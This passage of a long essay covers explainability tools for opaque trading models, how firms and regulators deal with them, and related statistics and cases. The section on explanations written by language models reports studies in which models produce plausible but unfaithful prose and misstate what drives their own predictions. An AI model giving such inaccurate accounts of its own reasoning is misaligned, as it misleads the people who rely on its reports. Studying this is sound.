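When there are many features, LIME tests a random sample of combinations, so two runs on the same forecast can give different explanations. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) notes that developers have used LIME in prototypes for financial risk, but that its stability is a concern. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that a linear explanation may fail if the model's behaviour changes sharply near the forecast. For example, a network might switch from buying to selling when volatility passes a threshold. They suggest measuring how well the small model fits and giving that figure to the user, and a risk manager should ask for it.

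### A readable copy of the whole model

Shapley values and LIME mostly explain one forecast at a time. A surrogate model imitates the opaque model across many forecasts, and is often a small decision tree. As *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) explains, the builder trains the tree on the opaque model's predictions rather than on real outcomes. A tree that imitates a trading network might have these rules: if volatility is above 2, sell; otherwise, if momentum is above 0.5, buy; otherwise, do nothing.

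The builder then runs both models on new data to measure the surrogate's fidelity, which is how often the two agree. In his own research, Bianchi trained a neural network on the effects of transaction costs and then used a surrogate to interpret it.

Imitating a network is much easier than forecasting the market, because the network always gives the same answer to the same inputs and the builder can run it on as many made-up inputs as they like. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) describes a method that chooses new inputs, runs the opaque model on them, and builds decision trees from its answers. On every problem the paper reports, these trees matched the opaque model better than trees from a standard algorithm did.

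A surrogate can closely match a complex model's predictions but reach them in a different way. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) separates external fidelity, whether the predictions match, from internal fidelity, whether the reasoning does. For example, a network might trade on the oil price while its surrogate uses airline shares, which often fall when oil rises. Their predictions would agree while that relationship held. If it broke down in a crisis, when the trader most needed an explanation, the surrogate would no longer describe the network.

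### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use interpretable models for important decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. If an explanation matched the opaque model perfectly, the opaque model would be unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which.

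One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores. That model depended on race, so ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on things like age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. She suggests calling results like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

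Rudin also thinks an explanation can make faults harder to find, because someone has to check two models. A trader who sees a strange explanation has to work out whether the network or the explanation is wrong.

Like Bianchi, Rudin denies that people have to choose between accuracy and understanding, but her answer is the opposite of his. She believes that when the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared measurements, interpretable models usually do about as well as opaque ones. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where different algorithms varied in performance by at most 1% on the same data. Interpreting the results helped the team find and fix errors in the data, which improved the predictions far more than switching algorithms did.

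A difference of 1% matters more in trading, where a strategy may depend on an edge that small. Rudin's experience includes financial risk assessment, but most of her examples come from criminal justice, healthcare and energy, where patterns are stronger and last longer than in share prices.

Her argument about fidelity applies more directly to trading. An explanation that is wrong one time in ten could still be useful if its errors were minor or random, but they may be neither. A surrogate tree built on past data has few examples of how the network behaves in a crisis, so it is likely to be least accurate in the conditions that worry traders most. Its builder can reduce the problem by running the network on invented crises, but has to guess what a crisis would look like.

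Her argument is weaker against Shapley values, which add up to the forecast if the software calculates them exactly. They can still mislead, but mostly because people read too much into them.

### What happens inside firms

Traders also try to understand opaque models by working with them. In *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability*, Borch and Min (2022) studied a trading firm that wanted to explain its deep neural network's predictions. They describe the effort as an interaction between people and machine with both anthropomorphic and technomorphic elements. Anthropomorphism generally means describing a machine in human terms, and technomorphism describing people in terms of machines.

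Borch and Min call this relationship "human–machine companionship", comparing it to companionship between species. The comparison suggests an understanding that comes from familiarity, which is very different from a list of Shapley values. Some quants say they have a "feel" for a model, much as a dog's owner can often tell what the dog is about to do without knowing anything about its brain. This familiarity takes time to develop, and it is hard to write down for a risk manager who has never worked with the model.

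The study covers one firm, and Borch and Min present the explanation as a goal its staff were pursuing. Borch doesn't seem to think such efforts have since made trading systems transparent. The University of Copenhagen's announcement of his 2026 book describes the systems as increasingly complex and opaque, even to their designers.

Other people in finance consider the problem solved. *The end of theory?* (Svetlova and Arnoldi, 2026) draws on 22 interviews and 75 hours of observation at industry conferences and exhibitions. At least four interviewees said they had dealt with explainability by using various post-hoc methods. The sample extends well beyond trading to commercial banking, credit, central banking and financial analysis, and the essay doesn't make clear how many of the four had trading models in mind. It also cites a 2024 Bank of England survey in which only 34% of financial firms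 said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% said they partly understood it.

Svetlova and Arnoldi think the confident interviewees are mistaken, because tools such as SHAP and LIME show correlations, not causes. One interviewee described credit models that gave applicants "length of employment" as a reason for rejection. The applicants couldn't tell whether they had been in their jobs too long or not long enough, so they had to imagine the connection themselves.

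This example shows a bad explanation more than a limit of the tools. A Shapley value has a sign, so it shows whether the person's length of employment raised or lowered the score. The lender could also run the model again with a longer or shorter employment period and see what changed. As Janzing and colleagues argue, the inputs cause the model's output, and an interventional explanation describes their effects.

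Svetlova and Arnoldi's argument is stronger when it concerns causes in the market. If momentum adds 6 basis points to a forecast, that shows how the model used momentum, but not why shares that have risen should keep rising. People need a theory for that, and the essay sets out three ways finance might use theory in future.

In one scenario, firms stop using theory and judge models only by how well they predict. Some firms already show signs of this. An AI developer at a large investment bank told Svetlova and Arnoldi that he didn't know any traditional financial models because he had trained in computer science. At one investment bank, the AI developers worked in a separate unit from the traditional quants and rarely exchanged knowledge with them.

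In another scenario, experienced people override a model when its output seems unreliable, or add their own explanation of why it works. One interviewee said people could take "whatever economic intuition story they want" from the results. Explanation tools could make this worse, because an analyst can easily build a story around a chart of the five most important inputs.

The remaining scenario combines machine learning with theory. Some practitioners start with factors that academic research supports and use machine learning only to group similar ones, so they can still give a reason for each factor. Svetlova and Arnoldi expect this to stay limited to smaller areas. They think firms will mostly do without theory, because connecting a model's output to theory is slower, harder and more expensive than relying on the output alone. Their guess is reasonable, but they call their study exploratory,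 and 22 people in such different jobs can't show how common any of the three scenarios is.

### Explanations written by language models

Many people find a chart of Shapley values hard to interpret. Some developers now use large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to explain the numbers in prose. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* warns that these explanations may be plausible without accurately reflecting the model they describe.

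*Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* (2026) gives language models SHAP results for forecasts of share returns and checks whether the text they write matches that evidence. In one experiment, the language models also received comparable past cases. People rated the resulting explanations as more useful, but the explanations scored no higher for faithfulness on the automatic tests. A firm that chooses explanations based on what portfolio managers like could therefore end up with text that is more persuasive but no more accurate.

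Language models can also be wrong about what drives their own predictions. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) had several models classify financial data and say whether each input made a particular answer more or less likely, then compared their answers with SHAP values, which measure each input's effect. In examples from two of the models, the model said an input had a positive effect when the SHAP values showed a strongly negative one. Asking the models for a rationale moderately improved the match.

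The language models in these examples had about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026 have, so newer ones may do better. The study also treats SHAP's results as the correct answer, although they can depend on which version of SHAP the researcher uses.

There is no fully reliable way to settle such disagreements. A common test of an explanation is to remove the inputs it ranks highest and see how much the model's output changes. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), such tests have severe limitations as measures of how faithfully an explanation reflects the model. One likely reason is that removing an input can create the same unrealistic combinations of input values that distort interventional Shapley values.

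### Which of a trader's questions these tools answer

Interventional Shapley values show traders reasonably well which inputs moved today's forecast, as long as the inputs don't overlap too much. They also help traders notice when a model relies on something absurd, such as a ticker letter or a figure that wasn't yet available at the time of the forecast. This works best when the inputs have recognisable names.

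The tools are less useful for predicting what a model will do next. In the example with inputs A and B, A's Shapley value is 6, but removing A cuts the forecast by 8, from 10 to 2. A different model could add 6 for A and 4 for B. Both models would have the same Shapley values today, but without A, the first would forecast 2 and the second 4. A trader who wants to know what happens if volatility triples should triple that input and run the model, without an explanation tool. A surrogate tree can suggest which scenarios to try, but the trader still has to check them on the network.

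None of these methods can show a trader why a pattern should make money or when it will stop. They can also mislead people about which inputs predict returns. Suppose a share's return over the past week reflects both company news and market movements, and only the company news helps predict next week's return. A good model will subtract the market's return to isolate the news. The methods may then give the market's return much of the credit, although it predicts nothing by itself. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) reports that several popular methods consistently give credit to inputs of this kind, though for Shapley values this may depend on the version.

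The hedge fund's managers wanted to know where their model's predictions came from. With today's software, a quant could probably have shown them in an afternoon which data the model was using. The software would have been little help if they wanted a reason to believe that ten good years of past results would continue.

Explanations also don't let a trader change one part of a model, whereas the curves of an additive model do. If a Shapley chart shows that a network relies too heavily on volatility, the trader can't reduce that reliance directly, because it is spread over thousands of weights. The quants can retrain the network and hope that nothing else changes, or the firm can limit the size of the network's positions, which it could have done without the chart.

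## The case for trading on models nobody can explain

Some firms trade on opaque models without requiring an explanation. Dario Villani, who runs the New York hedge fund Duality Group, thinks people should give up their need to understand. Risk.net's profile of him, *Why Dario Villani trusts machine learning*, begins in his childhood, when his father was convinced that anti-lock brakes would never do better than a driver's reflexes.

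The comparison with brakes only partly works. A driver doesn't need to know how the brakes function, but the engineers who designed them do know, and can test them repeatedly under the same laws of physics. A fund with an opaque model has nobody who understands how it works, and its market may change between tests.

### Patterns that come without a story

Villani also thinks machine learning is superior because it can spot economic patterns that people could not know intuitively, Risk.net reports in *Quants ‘running into walls’ with AI interpretability*. Traders compete away the profits from patterns they notice, and if someone can describe a pattern in a sentence, many others have probably thought of it too. A fund that accepts only signals with an economic explanation may therefore reject the ones that still make money.

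Voleon, a San Francisco hedge fund then managing $6 billion, told BusinessDay in 2019 that it needed no economic theory behind its trades. Most quants start with a hypothesis and test it on past data, then on live data. Voleon instead let its algorithms find patterns, most of which "have no simple economic rationale", according to its chief executive, Michael Kharitonov. When fashionable shares suddenly fell that September, many quant funds suffered, but Voleon's main fund gained 1.2%. This suggests that its patterns differed from those other quants were using, though one good month is very little evidence that they were real.

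A fund that stops requiring an economic rationale is more likely to trade on chance patterns, because they also lack a rationale and far outnumber the real patterns nobody can explain. Suppose a fund tests 1,000 candidate patterns, and its test passes 80% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. If the fund considers only patterns with a good rationale, perhaps one in ten is real. The test passes 80 real patterns and 45 false ones, so 64% of the patterns the fund trades on are real. If it considers any pattern, perhaps only one in a hundred is real. The test passes 8 real patterns and about 50 false ones, so only 14% are real.

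The fund can make up for this with a stricter test. If only 0.1% of false patterns pass, it ends up with about 8 real patterns and 1 false one. But it then needs about two and a half times as much data to keep passing 80% of the real patterns. A good rationale therefore reduces the amount of data a fund needs, and a fund with enough data can do without one.

The one-in-ten figure may also overstate how much an economic story helps. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann found that published predictors kept hardly more of their returns than predictors mined from accounting data, so a story may improve the odds by much less than a factor of ten.

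A weakness in Villani's argument is that another firm's neural network may still detect a pattern that people can't see. If several firms train similar networks on the same prices and are willing to trade without an explanation, they may find the same patterns and trade on them until they stop being profitable. An opaque pattern might still last longer than an obvious one.

At a 2019 hedge fund conference in the Cayman Islands, Michael Weinberg said that some managers required a strong economic rationale before they would use an algorithm, while others dismissed the need for one, according to Risk.net. Weinberg was chief investment officer of Mov37, which works with start-up funds on machine-learning strategies. He described a spectrum, from quants who used machine learning only when they understood it entirely to those who didn't need to know why they were generating alpha (returns beyond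 what market risk explains). He gave no figures for how many managers were at either end.

Joseph Simonian, then director of quantitative research at Natixis Investment Managers, spoke at the same conference and wanted quants to work out a coherent rationale before using a model. He also pointed out that some firms were struggling with machine learning but that nobody heard about it, because firms don't open funds based on failed efforts. The firms that speak up for opaque models are mostly the ones whose models have worked.

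### Firms that trade with deep learning

Villani believes Duality is one of very few investment firms that use machine learning to make the forecast itself, not just to process data or carry out trades, according to Risk.net's podcast *Dario Villani on managing a hedge fund with machine learning*. Several much larger firms now say they do this too, using deep learning (neural networks with many layers).

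Hudson River Trading, a US firm, calls deep learning "core to our trading" on its recruitment page, *Machine Learning at HRT*. In a 2025 episode of the Odd Lots podcast, *How Hudson River Trading Actually Uses AI*, its head of AI research, Iain Dunning, discussed the firm's attempts to predict short-term prices. XTX Markets, which trades more than $250 billion a day, is hiring for the same kind of work, and its job notice for a *Quantitative Researcher* says its models have progressed over the past decade from econometrics, the statistical methods economists use, through decision trees and neural networks.

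These firms are advertising for staff, so they have reason to make their models sound advanced. They also don't say they have stopped caring why the models work. In Young Cho, who helps lead machine-learning research at the trading firm Jane Street, gives a franker account in Signals and Threads' *Finding Signal in the Noise* (2025). When she joined about ten years earlier, researchers knew what each column of their data meant and could have written the model from scratch. The firm now makes predictions with deep neural networks, and its staff often can't understand all the input data or how the inputs interact. Cho said traders and researchers there "really want a model to make sense" and had found the change uncomfortable.

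Jane Street still uses simpler methods when data are scarce. Ron Minsky, Cho's colleague and interviewer, said that in those areas people need to think carefully about what they already know and how they set up the model. Elsewhere, he said, the firm could use scale, and its machine-learning models were driving a significant amount of its profit and loss.

AQR was slower to adopt machine learning. Its founder, Cliff Asness, once said that it worried him, especially with limited data, and that AQR's younger and older quants disagreed about it, Risk.net reported in *AQR’s Cliff Asness*. By April 2025, machine learning supplied about a fifth of the trading signals in AQR's flagship multi-strategy fund, according to Bloomberg Law's *AQR Bets on Machine Learning as Asness Becomes AI Believer* (2025). AQR has said that not all trading signals need economic theory behind them, according to a news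 report quoted in *AQR's Hard to Believe Study Spurs Clash* (2025).

### Who knows what in a machine-learning firm

In firms that use human-written rules, teams of traders often compete with one another. According to ScienceNordic, managers have trouble keeping track of what each team is building. The teams' algorithms may trade against each other, which can lose money and even be illegal.

Some machine-learning firms try to avoid working in silos. In WatersTechnology's *Prop Shop Culture*, Chris Donnan of Tyler Capital said the firm thought of everything it did as one system, and criticised the "independent silos" at other trading firms. On its recruitment page, *Exploring new frontiers in machine learning*, Jane Street also promises "no silos" and says researchers, engineers and traders sit a few feet apart. This makes sense if many people contribute to a shared model, because no team then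 has its own strategy to guard.

According to the University of Copenhagen, Borch's *Trading Beyond Understanding* uses the term "trading automatons" for systems that learn from markets and act on their own. His 2022 study compares the risks of trading on human-written and machine-generated rules. One is knowledge risk, the harm that can come from using or lacking certain kinds of knowledge. For example, a trader who writes a rule to buy shares after a sharp fall knows it depends on prices recovering. If a bank failure makes recovery unlikely, the trader can switch the rule off. A network might learn a similar rule from data without anyone knowing that it depends on a recovery. This gap in knowledge matters most when markets change dramatically, which is where Borch finds the main shift in knowledge risk.

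Borch also looks at principal-agent problems, which arise when someone delegates decisions to an agent whose interests or information differ from their own. ScienceNordic gives the example of Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore who hid his losses from the British bank Barings until the losses destroyed the bank in 1995. A bank can try to prevent this with contracts and with bonuses that reward the right behaviour. An algorithm might also learn to make money in unethical or illegal ways, but contracts and bonuses don't work on it.

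According to Borch, machine learning makes these problems worse and changes their form. One likely reason is that it makes quants harder to supervise. A manager can ask a trader to defend a rule the trader wrote. But if one quant tests a single network carefully and another tries thousands until one looks good, both can say that the model learned its rules from the data, so the manager has to find out how each of them tested it.

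In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Market Making* (2026), XTX Markets says that developing deep-learning models takes huge amounts of computing power at vast expense. As a result, it says, very few firms may be able to compete on the main trading venues, which would make the market fragile. If one of those firms had to switch off a model it didn't understand, few others could take over its trading.

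### What firms use in place of an explanation

A firm that doesn't require an explanation of a model relies heavily on out-of-sample tests to decide whether to approve it. Cho told Signals and Threads that these tests became more important as Jane Street's models became more complex. With a simple model and little data, researchers preferred to hold back only a few data points for testing, and relied instead on testing few hypotheses and thinking hard about which ones were plausible. With large models, she said, being sloppy about keeping the test data separate is "fatal".

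Minsky said that both approaches are disciplined. Researchers who use simple models restrict which ideas they will consider, while those who use complex models control the data and the evaluation instead.

That control is hard to maintain. Cho worries that several groups at Jane Street may explore similar ideas, so that results can leak from one to another even if each group follows the rules. A strategy may also look better than it was if a quant tests it from 2005 onwards using only companies that still exist, because the test leaves out those that have since failed. Minsky adds that a researcher who thinks they have changed one thing in a model may have changed six, because someone else has altered the code or the data in the meantime.

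A trial with a little real money can expose problems that past data can't. Backtests usually assume that a strategy's own orders don't affect prices, but Jane Street says its actions influence the data it is trying to model. Putting money into a new strategy gradually is therefore a further test, and Man Group first tried machine learning on a small portfolio. A small trial shows whether the software works and what small trades cost, but not what large trades will cost, because buying a million shares pushes the price up more than buying a thousand does.

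Firms also limit what a model can do. If a network outputs an order to sell 60,000 shares short and the limit is 10,000, the software sells only 10,000. People can write and understand a limit like this even when they can't understand the network. ScienceNordic reports that some people want to wrap self-learning algorithms in a "straight jacket" of such controls. It calls the controls important but says that choosing the right ones is difficult when nobody knows why the algorithm makes its decisions.

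The objection is stronger for some limits than for others. A firm can decide how much it can afford to lose by looking at its own capital, without knowing anything about the network. Limits on individual positions are less reliable. A network could hold 500 small positions, each within its limit, that would all lose money if interest rates rose. The firm can measure how the positions have moved with factors it knows about, such as interest rates or oil prices, but it may miss a factor it hasn't thought of. A limit on size also won't stop a model that has learned to mislead other traders with small orders.

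Once the model is trading, staff compare its results with what they expected from testing. Jane Street's researchers study their models' live trades. The comparison is more useful when results can quickly separate skill from luck.

### How long a record has to be

A t-statistic measures how many standard deviations a result is from what luck alone would produce on average. Traders often treat a t of 2 as the minimum for taking a result seriously. If returns are independent from one period to the next, a strategy's expected gain grows in proportion to time, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of time. This gives a simple formula:

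t ≈ Sharpe ratio × √years

A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs four years to reach a t-statistic of 2, while one with a Sharpe ratio of 8 needs about 16 trading days.

| True Sharpe ratio | Time to reach an expected t of 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years |
| 1 | 4 years |
| 2 | 1 year |
| 4 | 3 months |
| 8 | 16 trading days |

These times are averages, so a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 has only about an even chance of having a t-statistic of 2 or more after four years.

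A high Sharpe ratio usually requires a lot of trades. If trading costs nothing, the earlier forecast that is right 51% of the time has a Sharpe ratio of about 1 with 10 trades a day and about 8 with 635. It needs about 10,000 trades to reach a t-statistic of 2, which takes four years at the slower rate and 16 days at the faster one.

The speed also helps a firm notice when a model has stopped working. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 8 should lose money in only about one month in a hundred, so a losing month is a strong warning. With a Sharpe ratio of 1, a working strategy loses money in about four months out of ten and one year out of six. After a losing year, managers can't easily tell whether they would be abandoning a good strategy or waiting for a worthless one to recover.

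Asness has said that machine learning would probably be "a little harder to explain" to investors in a bad period, but that it is clearly worth it, according to the Financial Times' *Quant pioneer Martin Lueck warns against handing over trading to AI*. Bad periods are normal for slow strategies. A fund whose good strategy loses money in one year out of six will need a reason other than its latest results to keep using it.

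### The best of many attempts

The formula assumes that the firm tested one strategy. If it tested many and chose the best, luck alone can produce a high t. David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado, two researchers who study overfitting in backtests, give an approximation for the best result to expect from N independent strategies that are all worthless:

expected best t ≈ (1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(eN))

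Here γ is a constant of about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the values below it. For 1,000 strategies, the formula gives 0.423 × 3.09 + 0.577 × 3.38, or about 3.26. Over a ten-year backtest, that is a Sharpe ratio of 3.26 ÷ √10, or about 1.0, which matches the earlier estimate.

The table shows how this changes with the number of attempts. The last two columns show how long genuine strategies would need for their expected t to match the best result from luck.

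| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best t | Sharpe ratio in a ten-year backtest | Time needed at a true Sharpe ratio of 1 | Time needed at a true Sharpe ratio of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.50 | 2.5 years | 10 trading days |
| 100 | 2.53 | 0.80 | 6.4 years | 25 trading days |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.03 | 10.6 years | 42 trading days |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 1.54 | 23.7 years | 93 trading days |

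A firm with a very fast strategy could try a million versions and still tell a good one from a lucky one in less than five months of new trading, while a firm with a slow strategy can't do this with ten years of data even if it tries only a thousand. Villani's position is therefore much easier to defend for a firm that makes hundreds of trades a day than for a fund that changes its holdings once a month.

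The calculation gives some support to opaque models because it depends on how many strategies a firm tests, not on how complicated they are. A quant who trains one network with millions of parameters and tests it once on untouched data has made one attempt, while a quant who tries a thousand two-line formulas on the same data and keeps the best has made a thousand.

In practice, nobody knows exactly how many attempts to count. A thousand slight variations on momentum are not independent, so they are less likely to produce a good result by luck than a thousand unrelated ideas would be. But the official count may leave out attempts by other teams, or ideas that a researcher rejected after a quick look at a chart. A manager who wants to use the formula needs a record of everything people tried, including the failures.

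Outsiders have the same problem when they look at firms. If 100 funds with worthless models each traded for ten years, the luckiest would have a Sharpe ratio of about 0.8. Simonian pointed out that firms rarely advertise their failures, so an investor who sees that fund's record may not know about the other 99.

### What a good record can miss

Both calculations assume that the future will resemble the period in which the firm collected its results. A fast strategy can make 10,000 trades in 16 days, but they test it only in the market conditions of those days. If the market is calm throughout, the firm learns almost nothing about how the strategy would perform in a crisis.

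Cho told Signals and Threads that she was shocked to find that a financial crisis seems to occur roughly every year. At that rate, a 16-day trial will probably contain no crisis, while a slow strategy with a ten-year record will have gone through several. Making more trades during the trial doesn't help, because the firm has to wait for market conditions to change. A backtest can include earlier crises, but the next one may differ from them.

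Rare large losses can make a track record misleading even if market conditions never change. Suppose a strategy gains an average of 0.05% on 999 days out of 1,000, with a standard deviation of 0.1%, and loses 60% on the remaining day. Before the loss, its annualized Sharpe ratio is about 8, and it should reach a t-statistic of 2 in about 16 trading days. But over 1,000 days, the gains add up to about 50% and the one loss is 60%, so on average the strategy loses money.

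If the bad day can come at any time, there is a 98% chance that it won't come in the first 16 days and a 78% chance that it won't come in the first year. Until it comes, the record looks excellent and neither formula shows the risk. A trader who could read the strategy might notice that it makes money by, for example, selling other investors insurance against a crash.

A firm can look for such losses by running the model on simulated data. *Black-box model risk in finance* (2021) describes using accepted hand-built models to generate extra training data for neural networks that price options. A firm could simulate crashes in a similar way and see how its trading network responds. This would only cover the kinds of crash that the simulation's builders had thought of.

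Limits can protect a firm from losses nobody has foreseen, as long as they restrict the money at risk from the start. A rule to sell after a 5% loss doesn't help if the price falls 60% before anyone will buy. But if the firm puts only 2% of its capital into the strategy, a 60% loss takes only 1.2% of its capital. The same limit also reduces everyday gains, so the firm has to decide how much of the model's apparent profit to give up, without knowing how likely the large loss is.

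## Whom a model must be explained to: managers, clients and regulators

A fund that trades on an opaque model still has to persuade senior managers, clients or regulators that its tests and limits are good enough, and these groups tend to ask for different things. In three of the four cases below, the firm gave up its opaque model. In the other, it put the model aside for about two years and then traded on it.

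### Senior managers

The UK hedge fund's quant told Hansen and Borch that the managers had turned down the fund's best model as "too much of a black box", despite ten years of good backtests. The quant thought this was a shame. The interview took place between late 2017 and late 2020, but the refusal may be several years older, because the quant said only that the fund had the model "at some point".

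Hansen and Borch say people in finance are afraid of not knowing what is going on if a model starts "misbehaving". Suppose a fund buys shares that are about to join a stock index, because index funds will soon have to buy them. If the strategy loses money for six months, a manager can check whether index funds still buy on the same dates and whether other traders now buy earlier. With a neural network, the manager has little evidence except the losses, which may just be bad luck.

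Hansen and Borch also think opaque models change who has power in a firm. March and Simon observed that people who summarise evidence for others gain influence. A manager who approves a model without understanding it gives that influence to its builders. If the builders don't understand it either, Hansen and Borch argue, some of the power moves to the machine. Managers may therefore refuse a model partly to keep control of decisions they must answer for.

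BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, turned down two models at about the same time because its liquidity research team couldn't explain the results to senior management. The firm's neural networks had beaten other models in tests. "The senior people want to see something they can understand," Stefano Pasquali, the head of liquidity research, said at the Risk USA conference in November 2018, according to Risk.net's report, *BlackRock shelves unexplainable AI liquidity models*.

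These were risk models, not trading models. Liquidity risk is the danger that a fund can't sell its holdings fast enough at a reasonable price to pay investors who want their money back. To estimate it, a firm has to forecast how much trading the market can absorb and how much money investors will withdraw. For example, a fund might own 10 million shares in a company whose trading volume is 2 million shares a day. If the fund limits its sales to a fifth of that volume to avoid pushing the price down, it needs 25 trading days to sell them all. If investors want their money within a week, it has to sell faster and accept a lower price.

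Managers can come to trust a trading model by watching it make money with a small amount of capital. A liquidity model is harder to test in a trial, because its most important forecasts concern panics, which are rare. BlackRock's managers would learn little about how the networks would do in a panic from a year of accurate forecasts in a calm market. They therefore had a better reason to ask for an explanation than managers who can judge a model by its trial profits.

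### Clients

In 2019, JP Morgan launched a deep neural network to carry out currency trades, but it later phased the network out, according to WatersTechnology's *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos*. The bank cited the model's complexity and problems with interpreting data, and turned to less complex models that are easier to explain to clients.

The network was used for execution, which means carrying out a trade that someone has already decided to make. If a company wants to buy €200 million with dollars, one large order will push the price up. An execution algorithm splits the order into many small ones and determines when and how to place each one.

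A client can partly measure the result. If the market's average price over the hour was $1.1000 per euro and the client paid $1.1003, the difference on €200 million is $60,000. But the price may have moved for unrelated reasons, so one bad result doesn't show that the algorithm made a mistake. The client may want to know why the algorithm bought quickly at the start or waited until the end. The bank can explain this if the algorithm follows a simple rule, such as always aiming for 10% of the market's volume, but it may not be able to if the algorithm uses a deep network.

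In about 2012, engineers at the AHL unit of Man Group, a London investment firm, had a system that found profitable strategies in simulations, but they couldn't explain its trades, according to Bloomberg's *The Massive Hedge Fund Betting on AI*. Man usually moves its most promising ideas from testing to real money within weeks, but executives held this system back for longer tests before investing any client money. Luke Ellis, who was on the executive committee and later became chief executive, thought big clients would never accept "I can't tell you why" when the system inevitably lost some of their money.

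Ellis was right to plan for losses. Even a good strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 has about a 58% chance of at least one losing year over five years. If clients leave after that year, they miss any recovery and the fund loses their fees. An explanation that persuades them to stay therefore helps the fund even if it doesn't improve the forecasts.

In 2014 Nick Granger, a senior portfolio manager with a doctorate in mathematical logic, gave the system a small amount of money from a portfolio he managed. It made a profit, so he kept adding more. By 2015 AI was contributing roughly half the profits of one of Man's largest funds, AHL Dimension, although it controlled only a small part of the fund's assets.

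The AI may have produced half the fund's profits without earning much. Suppose some of a fund's other strategies gain 6% and the rest lose 5%, for a net gain of 1%. If the AI also adds 1%, it has produced half the profit. Man declined to comment on the fund's performance, so outsiders can't tell whether something like this happened.

Bloomberg's *Hedge Funds Beware* gives another reason for Man's caution. Anthony Ledford, AHL's chief scientist, said that colleagues resisted machine learning at first because they doubted that it worked. The team often expected it to fail when they tested it on past data. Ledford said that only rigorous testing gave them "sufficient comfort" to use it for clients. Executives may well have worried about explaining losses, while engineers worried that the models wouldn't make money. In both accounts, good results persuaded people without anyone having to explain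 the model first.

Man still tried to understand its systems. Bloomberg reports that people examine unusual trades before they go through, and that an "autopsy tool" helps engineers learn why the AI made certain decisions. Even so, Ellis thought using the technology took a leap of faith.

The clients he had worried about put in more money, and AHL Dimension's assets more than quintupled between the start of 2014 and 2017. In the first nine months of 2016, the fund lost 3.1% while the average hedge fund gained 4.2%. It managed $4.9 billion at that point and $5.1 billion the following year, so clients did not rush to leave. But the fund was still well ahead of the average over three years, and clients might be less patient after a large loss.

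Hansen and Borch name Man Group alongside BlackRock as a firm that shelved models it found too opaque. That was true of Man Group for about two years, and it then became one of the best-known users of machine learning in finance.

### What the four cases leave open

None of these cases proves that a firm lost money by refusing an opaque model. The UK hedge fund's best model could have done well for ten years by luck, so the managers may have either turned down a profitable strategy or avoided an expensive mistake. Nobody outside the fund can find out which, because it is anonymous and never traded on the model.

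Man's success shows only that one opaque system made money after a long trial, so it can't settle the question for the other firms either. If Granger's first small investment had failed, Man would probably have quietly shut the system down.

Four cases also can't show how often managers reject such models. The hedge fund's refusal is public only because a quant mentioned it in an anonymous interview, and BlackRock's only because Pasquali spoke about it at a conference. Other firms may have rejected or approved many such models without telling anyone.

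It is also hard to know how much the lack of an explanation mattered in each decision. JP Morgan named complexity as well as data interpretation, and a complex model costs more to run and maintain even if no client asks about it. The hedge fund's story comes from someone who helped build models there, and the managers might have given other reasons, such as doubts about the backtest. Telling a colleague that a model can't be explained may also be more polite than saying you don't believe the results.

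### What trading rules require

The main rules for trading firms don't require anyone to explain why a model made a particular forecast. They deal mostly with testing, documentation, limits and ways to stop an algorithm. This was the position in late 2026:

| Rules | Whom they cover | Is an explanation of outputs required? | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU algorithmic-trading rules (MiFID II and RTS 6) | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | No, but compliance staff need a general understanding of the algorithms | Testing, order limits, monitoring, records and a way to cancel all orders at once |
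| UK algorithmic-trading rules and a 2018 supervisory statement | Investment firms; the statement covers banks and the largest investment firms | No | Similar to the EU's; the statement adds a formal approval process and an inventory of algorithms |
| US market-access rule | Brokers with direct access to exchanges | No | Limits on credit and order size, and a yearly review of the controls |
| UK model-risk principles | Banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements | No, but explainability can affect how a bank rates a model's complexity | An inventory, independent validation and monitoring |
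| US model-risk guidance | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets | No, but measures of interpretability are one option | Recommends testing, validation and monitoring, but isn't enforceable |
| EU AI Act | Firms that supply or use AI systems in the EU | Not for ordinary trading models | Its strictest duties are for high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, and trading isn't on the list |

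MiFID II is the EU's main law on financial markets, and RTS 6 is the set of technical standards that applies it to algorithmic trading. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* explains that MiFID II requires firms to test their algorithms so that they don't contribute to disorderly markets or help anyone break the rules on market abuse. Firms must also check that their systems can cope with heavy trading. RTS 6 sets the level at twice the firm's highest trading volume of the previous six months, according to the law firm Linklaters.

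A firm can do all of this with a neural network it doesn't understand. To check for market abuse, for example, it can test whether the network places large orders and cancels them just before they trade, a common way to mislead other traders. This is a test of what the network does, so it works the same way for a two-line formula. The test can miss bad behaviour that appears only in unusual conditions, but so can tests of long human-written programs.

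RTS 6 comes closest to requiring an explanation in its rules on staff. Compliance employees must have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work, and must stay in contact with people who know the technical details. A regulator can also ask the firm to describe its strategies and the limits on them. A firm with an opaque network could probably satisfy both requirements by explaining what data the network uses, what it predicts, how the firm trained it and what can stop it, without explaining why it made a particular trade.

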